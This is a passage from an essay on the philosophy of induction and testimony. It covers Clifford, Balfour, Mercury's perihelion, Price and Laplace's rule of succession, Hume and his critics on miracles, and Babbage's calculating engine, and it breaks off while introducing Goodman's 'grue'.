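The same distinction limits what anyone can declare impossible. Clifford discusses an argument he knew from Herbert Spencer and traced to Kant. Space must be either infinite or bounded, and supposedly we can conceive of neither, so some philosophers concluded that human thought breaks down at the limits of existence.

Clifford answers that a boundary divides one part of space from another, so it makes no sense to ask whether space as a whole has one, though we can ask whether it contains a finite number of cubic miles. If there were no land, the sea would have no shore but would still have a finite area, and space might likewise be finite without a boundary. He agrees that we cannot at present conceive of infinite space, because nothing in our experience has taught us how, but he thinks new facts might teach us. He concludes that anyone who sets limits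 to human conception has to assume that "our previous experience is universally valid in a theoretical sense", which we do not know.

Someone who declares an event impossible because it conflicts with all experience makes the same assumption, though he would often be right to disbelieve a report of it. If a man says he measured a triangle in a field and its angles added up to 170 degrees, we should conclude that he made a mistake, because surveyors have tested that case thoroughly. If he says the same of a triangle between the stars, the surveyors' measurements give us much less reason to contradict him. A practically universal law counts more heavily against a report when the reported case lies within the range that people have tested.

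Clifford also held that without uniformity we could infer nothing. When newspapers printed a telegram announcing that Stanley had found Dr Livingstone in Africa, their readers relied on many regularities. They assumed that electricity behaved in the cable as it does in the laboratory, that the clerks did their usual work, that Livingstone's handwriting was still recognisable, and that Stanley had ordinary motives. They were entitled to be most certain about the electricity and least certain about the motives, because physicists know their laws much more exactly than anyone knows the laws of human action.

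He then imagines that psychology has become an exact science, so that testimony carries as much weight as physics, and that we have such testimony that a certain river runs uphill. He writes that "you could infer nothing at all" and would have to wait for further experience.

Clifford meant to show how completely inference depends on uniformity, but his example also shows a problem with treating regularities as perfect. If the laws about testimony and rivers both hold without exception, the report leads to a contradiction and nobody can learn anything from it. If we know only that both laws are practically universal, we can conclude that at least one of them fails in this case, judge which is more likely to have failed, and check the river.

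### Balfour's two criticisms

Some forty years later Arthur Balfour, the philosopher and former British prime minister, examined the assumption in a Gifford lecture, *Uniformity and Causation*. People commonly state it as the law of universal causation, that everything has a cause and the same causes always have the same effects. Balfour accepted that we must assume some form of regularity, but he thought this law claims too much in one way and too little in another.

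It claims too much because nature does not look perfectly regular. When an experiment goes wrong, we say that we observed badly or that some unknown condition interfered. Balfour thinks these explanations are true, but he asks how people who claim to learn everything from experience can be so sure of them in advance. If he cannot read a passage of a coded message, he blames himself, because he knows independently that the message has a meaning. Nobody has such independent knowledge about nature. Someone who relied on experience alone would accept what he finds, "a regularity which is real but incomplete".

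Balfour agrees that scientists keep discovering order where they had seen none, and says that we should redraw our map of the universe each time. But these discoveries do not prove that no disorder is left. He thinks we reject the idea of real lapses only because it conflicts with our ideal of what the material world should be. He also doubts that any experiment could persuade a scientist that the same physical causes had produced different effects.

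The law also claims too little, because a world could obey it and still teach us nothing. Balfour imagines a world in which its whole state at each moment strictly determines its whole state at the next. Write *S*₁, *S*₂, *S*₃ and so on for these states, and *f* for the rule that turns each one into the next:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t).$$

The same state would always have the same successor, but no state would ever recur. Balfour says such a world "might have a history, but it could never have a science". A complete history would show what *f* did to every past state, but not what it will do to the present one, which is new.

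Perfect uniformity is therefore not enough for prediction. We also need parts of the world to repeat while everything around them changes. Balfour calls this the principle of negligibility, which states that we may often treat an observed regularity as complete in itself and ignore nearly everything else. To predict how a stone will fall, we have to consider its height and weight but not the price of bread.

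We can sometimes prove that a circumstance is negligible. For example, we can calculate from the law of gravitation that the star Sirius pulls on Balfour's pen far too weakly to matter. But physicists learned that law by induction, and every induction already neglects something. Millions of circumstances were present at all past experiments and will be gone before the next one. We assume that none of them was necessary to the result, and Balfour warns that our trust "will sometimes be betrayed".

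The Indian prince's trust failed in this way. The temperature had never fallen low enough to freeze his water, so he treated its effect as negligible. Even perfect uniformity could not have helped him, because he could have been certain that water follows the same laws in Muscovy as in India without learning whether cold could change water.

Balfour thought that negligibility fails most often with people. He compares a flood rushing down a valley with the quiet life of an ordinary businessman. He holds that a mind with unlimited powers could calculate every eddy of the flood, however chaotic it looks, because each drop obeys known laws. Even that mind could not fully forecast the businessman, predictable as he seems, because no state of his mind ever recurs and nobody can divide it into parts that recur. Balfour offers no proof of this claim about the mind, and someone who thinks that the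 brain works mechanically will see no difference between the two cases. He also admits that in practice we predict our neighbours with some success, because circumstances leave them few options, and that he finds British weather harder to understand than British people.

People can also change circumstances that others have been neglecting. Until engineers built railways, nobody had travelled across England faster than a horse could carry him. The locomotive ended that regularity without breaking any law of physics. It is therefore evidence against assuming that something can't happen because it hasn't happened in a long record, but not against perfect uniformity.

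### Neptune, Vulcan and Mercury's orbit

A defender of exact laws can still argue that scientists who assumed them kept making discoveries for two centuries, and would probably not have done so if the assumption were false. Balfour replies that experience cannot prove a principle we need before we can infer anything from experience. This is Hume's circle again, and it is a fair reply to someone who wants a proof. But someone who already accepts induction may still ask how well the assumption of exact laws has served astronomers, who tested it in two famous cases.

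Uranus did not follow the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. Either the law was inexact, or something unknown was pulling on the planet. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each assumed that the law was right and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* recounts that Galle and d'Arrest found Neptune in September 1846. Clifford gave Adams the credit, but according to *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024), Neptune was within one degree of Le Verrier's prediction and ten degrees from Adams's.

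Le Verrier then studied Mercury. The perihelion, the point of its elliptical orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. Seen from the earth, it moves by about 5,599 arcseconds a century. Some 5,026 are only apparent, because the earth's axis slowly changes direction, and the pull of the other planets explains about 530 more. *The Weak Field Approximation of General Relativity* (2022) describes how Le Verrier used records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun between 1697 and 1848, and announced in 1859 that 38 arcseconds a century remained unexplained. Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43 in 1882. The unexplained motion alone would take three million years to carry the perihelion once around the Sun.

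Le Verrier again kept the law and proposed an unseen planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called it Vulcan, but it did not exist. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) reports that professionals and amateurs looked for it for a long time and sometimes believed they had seen it. A list from 1879 contains supposed sightings of such bodies crossing the Sun from 1761 to 1865.

Others tried changing the law. Newton's force weakens with the square of the distance, so the exponent *n* in 1/*r*ⁿ is exactly 2. For a nearly circular orbit, the angle that a planet travels from one perihelion to the next is

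$$\frac{360^\circ}{\sqrt{3-n}}.$$

If *n* is exactly 2, this is 360 degrees and the perihelion stays where it is. If *n* is slightly larger, the perihelion advances a little on every orbit. The astronomer Asaph Hall showed that *n* = 2.00000016, a difference in the seventh decimal place, would be enough to explain the advance of Mercury's perihelion that Le Verrier could not. This exponent gives an advance of about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the roughly 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

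Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the accepted explanation in 1915. In this theory a mass such as the Sun curves space and time around it, so Euclid's geometry is not exact there, as Clifford had allowed it might not be. The perihelion advances on each orbit by an angle, in radians, of

$$\frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)},$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Sun, *c* the speed of light, *a* the average of the planet's greatest and least distances from the Sun, and *e* a measure of how elongated its orbit is. Hall's exponent gives every planet the same advance per orbit, while Einstein's formula gives a smaller one to planets further out. Both match Mercury, but they differ for Venus and the earth. In the table below, the figures for Hall's exponent follow from the formula above, and the others come from *The Weak Field Approximation of General Relativity*.

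| Planet | Hall's exponent (arcseconds a century) | General relativity | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.0 | 42.98 | about 43 |
| Venus | 16.9 | 8.62 | 8.62 |
| Earth | 10.4 | 3.84 | 3.84 |

Both cases give little support to the assumption that every discrepancy has a lawful explanation, because no result could have counted against it. Astronomers made that assumption and eventually found an explanation each time, so the defender of exact laws can count both cases as successes. But he would have counted either a planet or a new law as a success, and if astronomers had found neither, he would have told them to keep looking.

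Le Verrier made a more specific assumption, that Newton's law as written was complete. This held for Uranus but not for Mercury. In 1859 he could not tell from his figures whether it would hold for Mercury, and if anything, Neptune gave him good reason to expect Vulcan. He was reasonable to look for it, but he would have been wrong to say that it must exist because nature is uniform.

The two cases do show why scientists should state their laws exactly. Mercury's leftover motion is less than one per cent of the total. If astronomers had claimed only that planets roughly follow Newton's law, they could have ignored it and lost their best early evidence for relativity. An exact law makes exact predictions, so people notice when it fails. This is a reason to adopt an exact law as a hypothesis and test it as severely as possible, but not to dismiss observations that conflict with it.

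General relativity is also an exact law confirmed only to the precision of our measurements. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* gives the part of the advance that Newtonian gravity doesn't explain as 43.03 ± 0.03 arcseconds a century, while general relativity predicts 42.98. *The Weak Field Approximation of General Relativity* claims that theory and observation still differ by at least 0.56 arcseconds a century. Even if that claim is mistaken, no measurement has shown the difference to be exactly zero.

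As with Clifford's triangle, the error in Newton's law is small only in the cases that astronomers could reach. In 1859 they could trust the law to predict the position of every known planet to within a small fraction of a degree for a century ahead, but they had no evidence that it was as accurate for orbits much closer to a massive body. A star as heavy as the Sun but much smaller could have a planet at a thousandth of Mercury's distance. If that planet's orbit had the same shape as Mercury's, Einstein's formula would give an advance per orbit a thousand times larger than Mercury's.

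## Price's tides and Laplace's sunrise

Le Verrier trusted Newton's law because it had passed almost every earlier test. A long record of success deserves some trust, and eighteenth-century mathematicians began to work out how much.

The simplest method is the *straight rule*, which Earman takes from Hans Reichenbach. It sets the probability that the next case will have some property equal to the proportion of past cases that had it. If nine out of ten past swans were white, the next one has a nine in ten chance of being white. If all of them were white, the probability that the next one won't be is zero.

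The straight rule works badly for short records, since it would make someone who had seen a single white swan certain that the next swan would be white. Even a long uniform record does not entitle anyone to complete certainty about the next case. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, points out that physicists have never seen a proton decay, yet they spend much time and money looking for such a decay. These experiments would make no sense to them if they gave proton decay a probability of zero.

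### The die with unknown faces

In the fourth of his *Four Dissertations* (1767), Richard Price, a dissenting minister who also wrote on the mathematics of insurance, attacked Hume's claim that uniform experience amounts to a proof. Price argued that experience, however uniform, does not prove that an event will happen next time, or even make it probable that the event will always happen.

Price asks us to imagine a solid with an unknown number of faces, which we can learn about only by throwing it. It has shown the same sort of face in a million throws. We should strongly expect to see that sort again, but we have no reason to think that all the faces are of that sort. If 1,600,000 faces were of that sort and one was different, the solid would still have a better than even chance of showing the same sort a million times in a row. A solid with only one sort of face could have produced the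 record, but so could infinitely many others.

Price took his mathematics from a manuscript that he had found among the papers of his friend Thomas Bayes, also a minister, and sent to the Royal Society. The manuscript, *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), works out the probability that the unknown chance of an event lies between any two limits, given how often the event has happened and failed. Price applied this to the tide. Suppose that it has come in on time a million times in a row, which would take about 1,400 years. He calculated a probability of 0.5105 that the odds on its coming in next time are better than 1,400,000 to 1, and a probability of 0.5352 that they are worse than 1,600,000 to 1. Someone who knew nothing else about tides should therefore put the odds at roughly a million and a half to one, rather than treat the next tide as certain.

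Hume took the criticism well. In a letter to Price, he called this way of putting the controversy "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", and asked for more time to consider it. According to Earman, nobody knows what Hume decided.

### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turned this kind of reasoning into a simple formula. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), he introduces the method with an urn containing two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and draws again. Both draws are white, so the urn holds either two white balls or one of each colour. Laplace treats these two possibilities as equally likely at the start.

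If both balls are white, two white draws are certain. If there is one of each colour, the chance of two white draws is ½ × ½ = ¼. The draws therefore favour two white balls by four to one, which gives that possibility a probability of 4/5 and the mixed urn a probability of 1/5. The chance that a third draw will be white is

$$\tfrac45\times1+\tfrac15\times\tfrac12=\tfrac{9}{10}.$$

A possibility's *prior* probability is the probability we give it before considering the evidence, and its *posterior* probability is the one we give it afterwards. Laplace's priors are not the only reasonable ones. If somebody had tossed a coin to choose the colour of each ball, a mixed urn would have been twice as likely as an urn with two white balls. After the same two draws, the probability that the third will be white would then be 5/6 instead of 9/10.

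With the tide there are more than two possibilities. Let *p* be the chance that it comes in on time on any given occasion. Bayes assumed that *p* is the same on every occasion, that the occasions are independent, and that someone who knows nothing else should consider all values of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. This last assumption is called a uniform prior. For a given value of *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ, so we average this over all the values:

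$$\Pr(n\text{ successes in a row})=\int_0^1 p^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* successes in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). To find the chance of *m* further successes when *n* have already happened, we divide this by the chance of the first *n*:

$$\Pr(m\text{ more successes}\mid n\text{ successes})=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

For a single further success, *m* is 1 and the chance is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is Laplace's *rule of succession*. It gives 2/3 after one success and 11/12 after ten.

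After a million successes, the chance of a failure next time is 1 in 1,000,002. This is a little higher than Price's odds suggest, because the rule averages over all values of *p*, including some that make failure much more likely. But the chance of at least one failure somewhere in the next million trials is

$$1-\frac{1{,}000{,}001}{2{,}000{,}001}\approx\frac12.$$

The same record therefore supports great confidence about the next case but very little about the next million. After a million safe crossings of a bridge, someone crossing it once has about a one-in-a-million chance of being on it when it fails, while the engineer who has to keep it open for another million crossings has about an even chance of seeing it fail.

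As *m* grows, the chance of *m* more successes falls towards zero, so a strictly universal law has probability zero after any finite record. As Earman notes, someone who reasons this way must be certain that an exception will eventually happen. This is as dogmatic as the straight rule. This zero probability comes from the prior. A law without exceptions requires *p* to be exactly 1, and a uniform prior gives every single value of *p* a probability of zero, which no run of successes can raise.

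An exact law can have a probability of zero without being self-contradictory. If someone picks a point at random on a line, the probability of picking any particular point is zero, but he still picks one.

### A prior for an exact law

The repair is to give the exact law some positive probability at the start. Let *k* be the prior probability that *p* is exactly 1, and spread the remaining 1 − *k* evenly over the other values. The exact law makes *n* successes certain, while the other possibilities together give them a chance of 1/(*n* + 1). The posterior probability of the law is therefore

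$$\frac{k}{k+\dfrac{1-k}{n+1}}.$$

Suppose *k* is 0.01, so we begin by thinking the law is probably false. After 98 successes, the law's probability is one half. After a million, it is about 0.9999. The chance of an exception in the next million trials is then about one in 20,000, compared with about one in two under a uniform prior.

The table shows what different people should conclude from the same million successes.

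| Starting point | Law never fails | Failure next time | Failure in the next million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | not covered | 0 | 0 |
| *k* = 0.01 | 0.9999 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| *k* = one in a million | about 1/2 | 1 in 2 million | about 1/4 |
| *k* = one in a trillion | one in a million | 1 in a million | about 1/2 |
| *k* = 0 | 0 | 1 in a million | about 1/2 |

The calculation does not determine which *k* to use. Earman thinks that rationality does not require any one set of priors, though he allows that a positive prior for a universal law is reasonable and sometimes useful. Because *k* is the probability of one particular law, a believer in perfect uniformity cannot conclude that *k* should be large merely because nature obeys exact laws. Even if he is certain that some exact law governs the planets, he has to divide his confidence among all the possible laws,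 including those that differ from Newton's in the seventh decimal place.

The formula also overstates the support for the exact law because it compares the law only with a smooth spread of other values. Suppose we also give some prior probability to the hypothesis that exceptions happen exactly once in a trillion trials. On this hypothesis, a million successes in a row have a probability of 0.999999, so observing them barely favours the exact law over it. Even if the law were practically universal in Clifford's sense, a million trials would not show whether it was also theoretically universal.

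The Indian prince was worse off, because no number of observations of warm water could change the odds between "always liquid" and "liquid when warm". His long record could make him very confident that warm water would stay liquid, but his opinion about cold water would still depend on his priors and on analogies such as molten tin.

### Betting on the sunrise

Laplace's most famous application of his rule was to the sunrise. He put the beginning of recorded history 5,000 years ago, or 1,826,213 days, and the sun had risen on every one of them. The odds that it would rise again tomorrow were therefore 1,826,214 to 1.

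Laplace was correcting the naturalist Buffon, who had said that after *n* sunrises the chance of a failure is 1 in 2ⁿ. After ten sunrises this is 1 in 1,024, while Laplace's rule gives 1 in 12. Buffon's number is close to the answer to a different question, which Price had considered in an appendix to Bayes's essay. Price imagined a man newly brought into the world who sees the sun set and then return once. He gave odds of 3 to 1 that there was "some probability" of another return, which Earman takes to mean a chance of at least one half. With a uniform prior, the probability that the chance is below one half is 1 in 2ⁿ⁺¹ after *n* returns. This probability shrinks quickly because a short record is enough to show that an event is more likely than not, but it takes a much longer record to show that failures are extremely rare.

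Laplace immediately added that the odds of a sunrise are "incomparably greater" than his figure for someone who knows what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing can stop it at present. The rule of succession is for someone who knows only the number of successes and failures. We also know that the earth turns, and that it would take an enormous force to stop it by tomorrow. Similarly, a man who knew only that Price's tide had come in a million times would think it had about a one in two chance of failing within the next 1,400 years. Someone who knows that the moon and the sun raise the tides would not bet on that failure at even odds, though he should allow some chance that his theory is wrong.

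Knowing the mechanism can also raise the estimated probability of a failure. After a hundred days of meals, Russell's chicken could use Laplace's rule to put its chance of being fed tomorrow at 101/102. Anyone who knew why the farmer kept chickens would put that chance much lower.

The answer also depends on what we count as a trial. Changing the unit of time makes little difference. The chance that the sun fails to rise at some point in the next year is 1 in 5,002 if we count 5,000 years, and about 1 in 5,004 if we count 1,826,213 days. The choice of which cases to treat as repetitions of the same experiment matters much more. If the prince counts 10,000 days on which he saw liquid water, the chance that the next day will be different is 1 in 10,002. If he counts climates, he has observed only one, and the chance that water behaves differently in the next is 1 in 3. For a question about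 Muscovy, the count of climates is more relevant, but he can't learn that from the rule.

All these calculations assume that the chance *p* stays the same. Laplace wrote that without this assumption, as when someone uses a new coin for every toss, past tosses "can shed no light upon the future". His earlier *Mémoire sur les probabilités* says that questions about the influence of past events on future ones depend on "a very delicate metaphysics".

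Price was therefore too quick to think that he had solved Hume's problem. Hume had traced our trust in experience to habit. Price answered that if he drew a white slip a hundred times running from a wheel with unknown contents, he would see by reason that most of the slips were probably white, and he thought we trust the laws of nature for the same reason. But he took for granted that nobody changes the contents of the wheel between draws. The corresponding assumption about nature is that it is moderately uniform, which is what Hume wanted justified. Someone who already makes this assumption can use the mathematics to work out how much to expect from it, and for that purpose the mathematics is much better than the straight rule.

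### Reports of events without precedent

Price's main target was Hume's treatment of witnesses. Hume had weighed the unlikelihood of a reported event against the unlikelihood that the report was false. Hume's critic George Campbell objected in *A Dissertation on Miracles* (1762) that these are different kinds of evidence. He said that subtracting one from the other is like concluding that eleven pence are worth more than seven pounds because eleven is greater than seven. He joked that a rule for converting both kinds of evidence to a common measure would bring lasting peace among scholars.

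The probability calculus contains such a rule, though it has not brought peace. Let *E* be the event and *t* the report of it:

$$\frac{\Pr(E\mid t)}{\Pr(\text{not }E\mid t)}=\frac{\Pr(E)}{\Pr(\text{not }E)}\times\frac{\Pr(t\mid E)}{\Pr(t\mid\text{not }E)}.$$

The left side is the odds on the event after we hear the report. They equal the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely we were to get this report if the event happened than if it did not.

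Campbell imagines a ferry that he has known to make two thousand safe crossings. A stranger says he has just seen it sink. By the rule of succession, the odds against a loss on the latest crossing are 2,001 to 1. Suppose a stranger who had seen the wreck would mention it half the time, and one in 20,000 would invent the story if the ferry were safe. The likelihood ratio is then 10,000, and the odds are about 5 to 1 that the ferry has sunk. If Campbell then learns that the man enjoys frightening travellers and would invent such a story one time in twenty, the ratio drops to 10 and the odds are about 200 to 1 that the ferry is safe.

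The formula shows that past experience always counts, through the prior odds, although Campbell thought it hardly counts once witnesses have spoken. The straight rule is so harmful because it can set those odds at zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no number of honest witnesses could persuade anyone that the ferry had sunk.

Price's best example is a newspaper that is right two times out of three. It mostly reports uncommon events, such as a man living into his hundredth year, a death by lightning, or the birth of triplets. If it prints nine such reports, six are probably true. But someone who followed Hume's rule would reject all nine, because each event was much less likely beforehand than a mistake by the newspaper.

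A lottery shows how a mediocre witness can overcome such long odds. Suppose there are 50,000 tickets, and a witness who names the winner correctly nine times out of ten says that ticket 1,500 was drawn first. The prior odds against this are 49,999 to 1. If another ticket won, the witness has one chance in ten of making a mistake, but he could then name any of 49,999 wrong tickets. The likelihood ratio is

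$$\frac{0.9}{0.1/49{,}999}=449{,}991,$$

and the odds after his report are 9 to 1 in favour of ticket 1,500. The improbability of the winning number cancels out, because a mistaken witness was equally unlikely to name that number.

It doesn't cancel out if mistakes tend to produce the same false report. Price made this point about liars. He said we should hesitate if we heard that ticket number 1 had been drawn first, or a number on which someone had placed a bet, because people like to invent such reports. If half of the witness's false reports named the ticket in question, the likelihood ratio would be only 18, and the odds would be about 2,800 to 1 against his report being true.

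But Price overlooked that honest mistakes can have the same effect. He imagines an honest witness who is mistaken one time in ten and who reports that someone drew a black ball from a heap. Price wrongly thinks this report makes the odds 9 to 1 that the ball was black, even if the heap contained 99 white balls and one black one. The only mistake the witness can make about a white ball is to call it black, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The prior odds of black are 1 to 99, so after his report the odds are 11 to 1 that the ball was white.

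In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, Millican gives a medical example of the same error. A genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it is right 99.9 per cent of the time whether or not the patient has the condition. If Fred tests positive, his chance of having the condition is only 1 in 1,002, because the test gives about a thousand false positives for every true one. Most people think he almost certainly has it. Hume's rule gives the right answer in Fred's case, since a mistaken test is much more likely than the condition. Millican thinks Hume deserves credit for warning people not to ignore how rare a thing is to begin with.

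Millican concedes that Hume's rule fails for lotteries and for most ordinary news. In 1967, a horse called Foinavon won the Grand National at 100 to 1 after a pile-up stopped the leaders. A listener would have been right to believe the BBC's report, even though the BBC makes mistakes more often than such races happen. Millican therefore proposes a better rule, that testimony can establish a miracle only if the miracle was more likely to happen than such a report was to appear without it. This follows from the formula for odds, provided the miracle is very improbable.

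On this version, Hume's suspicion of religious miracles looks more reasonable. Earman considers a miracle with a prior probability of one in a hundred million. A believer who saw it would almost certainly report it, so his report makes the miracle more likely than not only if the chance of his reporting it when it didn't happen is below about one in a hundred million. Believers deceive themselves, and occasionally others, much more often than that. Earman sees good sense in this argument but denies it shows that no testimony could ever be enough.

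Several witnesses can provide much stronger evidence than one. If each of four independent reports is a hundred times likelier when the event has happened, together they multiply the odds by a hundred million. That would turn odds of a million to one against an event into odds of a hundred to one in its favour. Millican objects that we must also *know* that the witnesses are independent, and that followers of the same religion rarely are. Testimony becomes weaker when each witness merely repeats the last. Laplace calculated that if a story passes through twenty people, each reliable nine times out of ten, the chance that it arrives intact is less than one in eight.

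This is why independent reports of ice should be such strong evidence for the prince. One traveller might invent a story about solid water to amuse him, but merchants who had never met would be unlikely to all invent the same story.

### Did Hume use the straight rule?

Earman accuses Hume of using an even stronger version of the straight rule, in which once we have examined enough cases without finding an exception, the probability that none exists is 1. Earman cites Hume's statements that proofs from experience "leave no room for doubt or opposition" and that it is "more than probable" that all men must die and that lead cannot hang unsupported in the air. He also cites Hume's remark, in a 1761 letter to Hugh Blair, that the proof against a miracle "implies no doubt". Earman concludes that for Hume the probability of a miracle was "flatly zero", and calls Hume's argument very crude.

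Millican replies that Earman left out the part of the sentence to Blair about degrees of proof. No proof could overcome another if every proof gave its conclusion a probability of 1.

Earman does leave out the end of the sentence when he first makes his accusation. But he quotes it nine pages later, where he says that Hume can weigh one proof against another only if he gives up the straight rule. Earman and Millican therefore agree about what the weighing requires. Earman thinks Hume relied on the rule and then tried to distance himself from its consequences, while Millican thinks Hume never accepted it.

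*Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* (Vanderburgh 2005) adds two arguments on Hume's side. One is that Hume allowed that the sun might not rise tomorrow and that the next loaf might not nourish us, so he cannot have given either regularity a probability of 1. This does not follow, because Hume meant that we can conceive these failures without contradiction, and an event with probability zero can still be conceived, such as the random choice of a particular point on a line.

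Vanderburgh also argues that Hume did not think of evidence in numbers at all. Hume's scale ran from "not proved" to "proved", as in a court of law, where medieval jurists counted a single witness as half a proof. On this view, Earman is applying the mathematics of dice to a different way of weighing evidence. But Hume himself weighed mixed evidence by subtraction, so a critic can reasonably use arithmetic too.

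Vanderburgh quotes better evidence, a note in the *Enquiry*. Hume says there that if we follow Locke in dividing all arguments into demonstrative and probable, we have to say it is "only probable" that all men must die. He introduces the word "proof" to bring his language closer to common use. So a proof is a very strong argument of the kind Locke called probable, not a new kind of certainty. Together with the degrees of proof in the letter to Blair, this makes Millican's reading more likely than Earman's.

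Earman is still right that Hume had no good way to measure how much doubt a uniform record leaves. In the case of Price's tide, Hume would subtract zero from a million, and the result does not measure how likely the tide is to fail.

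## Babbage's calculating engine and Goodman's emeralds

Price and Laplace worked out how strongly a long record supports the pattern in it, and took for granted that everyone agrees what the pattern is. But several patterns can fit every case in a record and lead to different predictions for the next one. For example, most people would continue the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, since each number is double the last. But the same series can come from counting the regions of a circle after drawing a straight line between every pair of points marked on its edge. One point leaves the circle whole, and two, three, four and five points divide it into at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points divide it into at most 31. Someone who knows whether the numbers came from a circle or from bacteria that divide every hour can say how the series continues, but nobody can tell from the five numbers alone.

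The logician and economist W. S. Jevons, in *The Principles of Science* (1874), thought that all induction has this difficulty. We think of a possible law, deduce what would follow from it, and check whether the facts agree. Jevons said he recognised 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 at once as a geometrical progression, but only because he already knew such series. Laws of nature often concern quantities, and the possible hypotheses are then "infinite in variety". Forecasters who fit rival curves to the same record of AI progress face the same problem. Jevons concluded that the uniformity of nature is "an ambiguous expression".

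### An engine that counts to a hundred million

In *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837), the mathematician Charles Babbage asks his reader to imagine sitting in front of a calculating engine and watching a wheel that shows a new number each time it moves: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. He asks how long the reader would count before being convinced that the series would continue. Babbage thinks some people would be satisfied after a hundred terms, few would doubt after five hundred, and after fifty thousand the belief would be almost irresistible. The engine continues in the expected order as far as 100,000,001, and then departs from it.

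| Number expected | Number shown | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 0 |
| 100,000,001 | 100,000,001 | 0 |
| 100,000,002 | 100,010,002 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,003 | 100,030,003 | 30,000 |
| 100,000,004 | 100,060,004 | 60,000 |
| 100,000,005 | 100,100,005 | 100,000 |
| 100,000,006 | 100,150,006 | 150,000 |

Each excess is 10,000 times a triangular number. The triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on) are the running totals of the natural numbers. This new pattern lasts for 2,761 terms. Another then holds for about 1,430 terms, and another for about 950.

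The pattern changes without anyone touching the engine. Babbage says that 100,010,002 was "as necessary a consequence of the original adjustment" as any number before it. A version of the passage in *Babbage's Calculating Engines* (1889), a collection of papers about his machines, asks how confident the reader would be "supposing its adjustments to remain unaltered". The reader can therefore assume that nobody will tamper with the engine, but he will still be wrong about the next number.

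Babbage doesn't give the setting that produces these numbers, but it is easy to find a single rule that produces the ones in the table. Let *a*ₙ be the number that the wheel shows at turn *n*, and *d*ₙ the step to the next number. Both start at 1. Let *h*(*a*ₙ) be the digit in the hundred-millions place of *a*ₙ, which is 0 for every number below 100,000,000. The rule is

$$a_{n+1}=a_n+d_n,\qquad d_{n+1}=d_n+10{,}000\times h(a_n).$$

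The engine follows the same rule throughout. While the digit is 0, the step stays at 1 and the engine counts up by one. When the digit becomes 1, the step grows by 10,000 at every turn, so the engine adds 10,001, then 20,001, then 30,001.

This rule can't be Babbage's own, because an engine that followed it would leave the triangular pattern after 142 terms instead of 2,761. The two rules give the same first 100,000,143 numbers and then differ. Babbage supposed that an engine might make ten turns a minute, or about 526 million in a century. At that speed, someone who watched day and night would see the first break after 19 years. Until then, he would have no evidence to favour either rule over plain counting.

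After 100,000,001 successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 100,000,003 chance of failure next time, but the failure was certain from the start. The rule requires a constant chance. The chance here was not constant, and an observer could not have discovered this by counting more carefully.

Babbage's example shows that a uniform law need not produce a uniform appearance, so an event can be new to everyone who has watched a process and still break none of its laws. Balfour's determined world, whose states never recur, is an extreme case. Babbage's own example from nature is the caterpillar. The laws of its life seem to have nothing in common with those of the butterfly's, but both follow from what was already in the egg. He thought the same might be true of the long succession of species in the fossil record. According to The Victorian Web, *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*,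 an early book on evolution published anonymously, used the engine to illustrate how natural law could work.

A change of pattern may also depend on circumstances rather than a count. In a note reproduced by The Victorian Web, Babbage says that a more powerful engine he began to design in 1834 could switch from one calculation to another at a fixed moment or "contingent on certain events". Water behaves like an engine set to switch when a certain event occurs. The event is sufficient cold, which never came in the prince's country.

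### Explaining any break after it happens

Babbage wanted to show that God could have arranged the whole history of the world by one law at the beginning. He imagined a second engine that shows the same numbers as the first, but whose maker has to adjust it before every change. He thought the first engine's maker showed far greater skill, and that a God who foresaw everything was greater than one who kept intervening.

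This comparison helps him only if the world resembles the first engine. Nobody could find that out from the numbers, because both engines show the same ones. An observer would have to look inside the case or see the maker at work. Beckett and Huxley faced a similar difficulty in telling a miracle from the effect of a higher law not yet known.

There is a more serious objection to the idea of a higher law, which is that we can find one for any break whatever. Suppose the wheel has shown 1, 2, 3 and 4, and let *c* be any number at all. The formula

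$$n+\frac{(c-5)(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)}{24}$$

gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first four terms, because one of the brackets is then zero, and *c* for the fifth. If the next number is 5, the formula reduces to plain counting. If it is 29, or minus a million, the formula covers that too. A mathematician can write a similar formula for a record of any length. So when someone says that a strange event must follow from some higher law, he can't be wrong, but he has also told us nothing about what to expect. He would have said the same whatever had happened.

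The objection is fair against anyone who uses the engine to make a particular wonder more credible. Like Mozley's doubt about induction, the possibility of a higher law supports no wonder more than another. But the objection does not refute Babbage's main point that a break in a pattern may be lawful. The engine's built-in rule also differs from a formula made up afterwards, because it allows only one number at each turn. Anyone who learned the rule at the start could have named 100,010,002 nineteen years in advance. To predict a break, we need to know the particular rule, and we can't infer it from the general claim that a rule exists.

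### Emeralds that are green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the difficulty sharper in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Everyone who relies on induction thinks that the green emeralds people have found so far are a reason to expect green ones in future. Goodman invented another property that all those emeralds share. Choose a future date, say the start of 2050. An object is *grue* if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. Writing *E* for "someone examines it before 2050", *G* for green and *B* for blue, the definition is

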